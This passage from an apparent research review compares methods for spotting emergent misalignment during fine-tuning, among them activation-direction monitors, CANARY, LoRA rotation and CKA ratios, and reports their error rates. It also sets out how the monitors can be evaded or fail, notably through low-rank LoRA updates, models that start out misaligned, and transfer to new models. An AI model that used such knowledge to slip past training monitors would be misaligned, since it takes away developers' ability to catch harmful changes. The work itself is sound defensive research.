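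*Concept Influence* (2026) uses a similar design to study two traits, evil and sycophancy, after fine-tuning on data such as insecure code and maths answers with mistakes. It finds that examples within one dataset differ in how misaligned they are, and that training on the more misaligned ones produces models with stronger traits. Ranking examples this way could help a developer find the cause of a known problem, but it doesn't show whether a similarity matrix would have revealed the problem during training.

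### Seven directions

The strongest evidence on checkpoints comes from Nghiem and colleagues' direction-based monitor. Besides harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking, its traits are helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The researchers wrote five instructions that call for each trait and five that oppose it, and paired every instruction with 30 questions. With h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ as the average activations under the two kinds of instruction, the direction is

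d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

The movement along it at a checkpoint is

Δs = (h̄_checkpoint − h̄_start) · d

where h̄ is now the average over the probe prompts. The monitor divides the results by the length of h̄_start so that they are comparable across models.

To turn the seven numbers into an alarm, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. Every ten steps, they asked the model 72 of Betley and colleagues' questions and recorded the share of misaligned answers. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this share from the seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%, and a checkpoint counts as dangerous when the measured share does.

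The 468 test checkpoints came from three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and the number sequences. The table compares the seven directions with simpler signals:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of the change in average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
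| Size of the LoRA update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the LoRA update, whole model | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Measuring the LoRA update separately in each layer works much better than taking its norm over the whole model, so the whole-model result understates what weight-space signals can do. Zhang and colleagues found that within one harmful dataset, misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. But the loss also falls during harmless training, so a low value doesn't identify a dangerous run.

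Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each is a direction in a model's activations that represents a single character trait. To build the one in the table, Nghiem and colleagues had each model write answers under evil and under helpful instructions, then took the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers. This vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

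The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The honesty direction alone missed 2.8%, but the harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness directions together missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint.

The low error rates also depend on the random forest. With the same seven numbers, a linear model missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, had the best AUROC on the calibration data, but it flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints in the test.

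The monitor usually raises the alarm on time but gives little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured share crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The average lead was only 0.4 training steps.

### Reckless and careful answers to the same prompts

All 12 of the safe test runs used the number sequences, which barely changed the activations, so it was easy to avoid false alarms in those runs. Nghiem and colleagues therefore added a harder test using prompts about extreme sports, each with a reckless answer and a careful one written by GPT-4o. They trained every model on 1,000 reckless answers and, separately, on the matching careful ones, with three seeds each.

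Training on the reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model. Training on the careful answers led to a rate of at most 0.5%, even though it also changed the activations considerably. Along the seven directions, this change was 72% as large as the change from reckless training in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. A monitor that tracked only the size of the change would have had trouble telling the two kinds of training apart. The random forest flagged only 2 of the 216 safe checkpoints, which is good evidence that the combination of directions contains information about harm.

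The monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints, including 4 of the 8 from Qwen. All six had misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, just above the threshold. With 72 questions, one answer changes the rate by about 1.4 points, which could decide whether such a checkpoint counted as safe or dangerous. The misses are less worrying than the 50% miss rate for Qwen suggests, but they show that the monitor is unreliable for mild misalignment.

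### Changes that require recalibration

The monitor became much less reliable when the training differed from the runs it had learned from:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | 21.7% |
| Qwen with 14 billion weights, using calibration from the smaller models | 100% |
| The same model after its own calibration | 16.4% |
| Phi-4 with 14 billion weights, using calibration from the smaller models | 0% |
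| Starting from a model that was already misaligned | 100% |
| Calibration without harmful advice or reckless sports | 68.0% |

The monitor probably failed on already misaligned models because it measures change from the start of training. A model that has already moved towards harmful behaviour may not move much further. Recalibration helped only partly. With a threshold of 22%, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others.

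The last row shows how much the method depends on prior examples of misalignment. Without those datasets, the calibration runs for two of the four models contained no dangerous checkpoints. A developer would have to deliberately produce some misaligned models before using the monitor, and the calibration might not cover a new kind of misalignment.

Even rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%. The AUROC barely changed, so the monitor still ranked the checkpoints well but needed a new threshold.

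### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes a method that needs neither chosen traits nor examples of misaligned models. For each prompt x, it subtracts the original model's last-token activation from the fine-tuned model's. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model then splits this difference Δh(x) into features. The method removes features that mostly reflect style and formatting, and takes the squared length of what remains:

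S(x) = ‖filtered Δh(x)‖²

It averages this score over 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and compares the result with clean fine-tunes. This is an activation signal but not a relational one, because it compares each prompt's activation with that prompt's earlier activation, not with other prompts. Unlike a direction-based signal, it measures only the size of the change within a filtered set of features.

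In the main experiment, Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical data and fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The monitoring score had an AUROC of 1.000 at every harmful share from 1% to 20%. A method that exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs found harmful answers only when the share was at least 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score was not responding to every kind of new data. In a run with 5% harmful data, the alarm went off at the first saved checkpoint, while a clean run never triggered it.

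The features may also help repair a model. Suppressing a small group of them while the model was in use reduced the share of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making the text less fluent.

Results on other models were mixed. With 5% harmful data, three of the four models had an AUROC of at least 0.95, but SmolLM2 reached only about 0.82 because its scores varied much more after clean training. Rewriting the harmful advice in clinical language did not help an attacker. Low-rank fine-tuning did:

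| Harmful share | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.000 | 0.815 |
| 5% | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| 15% | 1.000 | 0.862 |

Parekh argues that this evasion is self-defeating, because a low-rank update also limits how much harm an attacker can add. Nghiem and colleagues' results only partly support this. When they reduced the rank from 16 to 4, average misalignment fell from 23% to 7%, but Mistral still reached 18%. Bao and colleagues' tests of TRACE used LoRA, and the low rank may also explain why CANARY did poorly in them.

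The gap between contaminated and clean scores hardly grew with the amount of harmful data, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful data assumes that the gap is proportional to the share, which would make it 20 times as large at 20% as at 1%. So the score may partly reflect some other difference between the training runs.

It's also unclear whether the model's values had changed at the lowest shares of harmful training data. Parekh describes the harm as latent, but the output test used only 30 prompts, and finding no harmful answers among 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0 to almost 10%. CANARY's result at 1% is therefore best understood as detecting harmful training data, which a developer would still want to know about.

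### A sudden turn in the weights

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a sudden rotation of the LoRA weights accompanies emergent misalignment. They used a rank-1 adapter and compared the movement of its vector B, written v here, before and after each step t:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

This weight-space signal is −1 if the vector continues in a straight line and +1 if it turns back the way it came.

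Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no consistent link between the rotation measure and behaviour. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. In the first risky phase, the measure peaked at about step 200, but they saw no matching change in misaligned answers. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm did not clearly spike when misalignment began.

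This is a reason not to rely on rotation, though the failed replication also has a weakness. Rao and colleagues measured the rotation in runs with a single rank-1 adapter, but compared it with a misalignment curve from runs with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Misalignment could have begun at a different step in the two settings.

In their experiment, about 40 safe examples at first seemed enough to realign the model, and later training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. A similarity matrix could mislead a developer in the same way, by grouping answers by length when the developer thinks it is grouping them by harmfulness.

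### Which shifts a similarity matrix detects

Because centring removes any shift that all prompts share, the success of the seven directions is no evidence for or against relational monitoring. A similarity matrix can detect the change only if some prompts shift more than others. Suppose that prompt i moves by sᵢ along a direction of length 1, that the average movement is s̄, and that the prompts did not vary along this direction before. The centred similarity of prompts i and j then changes by

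(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Two prompts become more alike if both move more than average or both move less, and less alike if one moves more and the other less. The following table splits the probe set into two equal halves:

| Shift of first half | Shift of second half | Average shift | Change in similarity within a half | Change between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
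| 4 | 0 | 2 | +4 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

The average is the same in the first three rows, but the matrix changes by different amounts. In the last row, a large change shows up in the matrix but not in the average. The two signals could therefore complement each other.

However, the matrix does not show the direction of the shift. Reversing the sign of every sᵢ leaves all the products unchanged, so moving towards harmlessness has the same effect on the matrix as moving away from it. To interpret the change, a developer would need to know which probes are harmful and see which other probes those had moved closer to.

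### How uneven the shifts are

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that real shifts are partly shared across prompts and partly uneven. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice or insecure code, then measured how the activations changed on the training prompts and on prompts about other subjects. They tried to reconstruct the change on each of the other prompts from the principal components of the changes on the training prompts. With 128 components, the average cosine similarity between reconstructed and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9. Activations on the other prompts therefore moved in broadly the same directions as those on the training prompts, which would make much of the change hard to see in a centred matrix.

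Some prompts moved more like the training prompts than others did. The best predictor of this was how much a prompt's activations had overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked in a layer halfway through the model, and 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained less than 5% in either layer.

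These measurements are relational evidence because they compare shifts across prompts, although Zhang and colleagues did not use them to raise an alarm. The measurements suggest that a probe set should include prompts both close to the training data and far from it. If all the probes were equally far away, the differences between their shifts might be too small to detect. However, the activation experiments used only harmful fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on harmless financial advice might also shift activations more on financial prompts than on others, and a monitor would have to tell the two cases apart.

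### CKA on harmful and harmless requests

In the test closest to relational monitoring, Zhu and colleagues studied fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematical, coding and general reasoning. This training raised the share of harmful requests that a Qwen model with 3 billion weights fulfilled from 10.0% to 20.3%. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the share rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. Two training runs on a 14-billion-weight version did not have this effect.

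To find the layers involved, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning on 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, computing CKA for each set separately. Their measure is the ratio

r = (1 − CKA on harmful requests) / (1 − CKA on harmless requests)

A value above 1 means that the similarities among harmful requests changed more than those among harmless ones. The next table shows selected layers, numbered from 0:

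| Model | Layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3 billion | 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 3 billion | 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3 billion | 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7 billion | 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7 billion | 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |

The high ratio in layer 6 means little, because both changes are tiny. The main peaks are in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model and 15 to 19 of the larger one. CKA on harmful requests is lowest in the last layer of the smaller model, but it fell almost as far there on harmless requests. The comparison with harmless requests is valuable because a monitor that tracked only harmful ones would have flagged that layer.

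Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's activations. After fine-tuning, one classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy, but another that predicted whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This suggests that the model still distinguished the two kinds of request but had become less likely to refuse harmful ones. But the refusal classifier failed at every layer, so its failure doesn't confirm that the layers with high ratios are special.

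The best evidence that the ratio is useful comes from an attempt to repair the models. During fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues penalised movement along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the larger model, applying the penalty to layers 15 to 19 reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled to 11.3%. Extending it to layer 23, which added three layers with ratios below 1, raised the share to 19.3%. In the smaller model, penalising the peak layers reduced the share only to 18.7%, and the researchers had to include layers 19 to 32 to reach 10.0%. The ratio therefore helped identify where to apply the penalty, but penalising only the peak layers was not enough in the smaller model. Each result comes from a single random seed.

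They also found that requests shifted unevenly along the refusal direction. Among requests whose harmfulness score changed, the size of the score change correlated with the shift at 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger one. They interpret this to mean that requests that moved further from refusal received more harmful answers. By their definitions, though, a positive correlation should mean the opposite, so they may have subtracted the scores in reverse order.

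The CKA ratio is still far from usable as a warning during training. Zhu and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of each model. They give layer profiles only for the two models that became less safe, so the same peak might appear in a model whose safety did not change. The ratio also cannot be used to test whether harmful examples move closer together, because CKA falls whether they move closer or farther apart.
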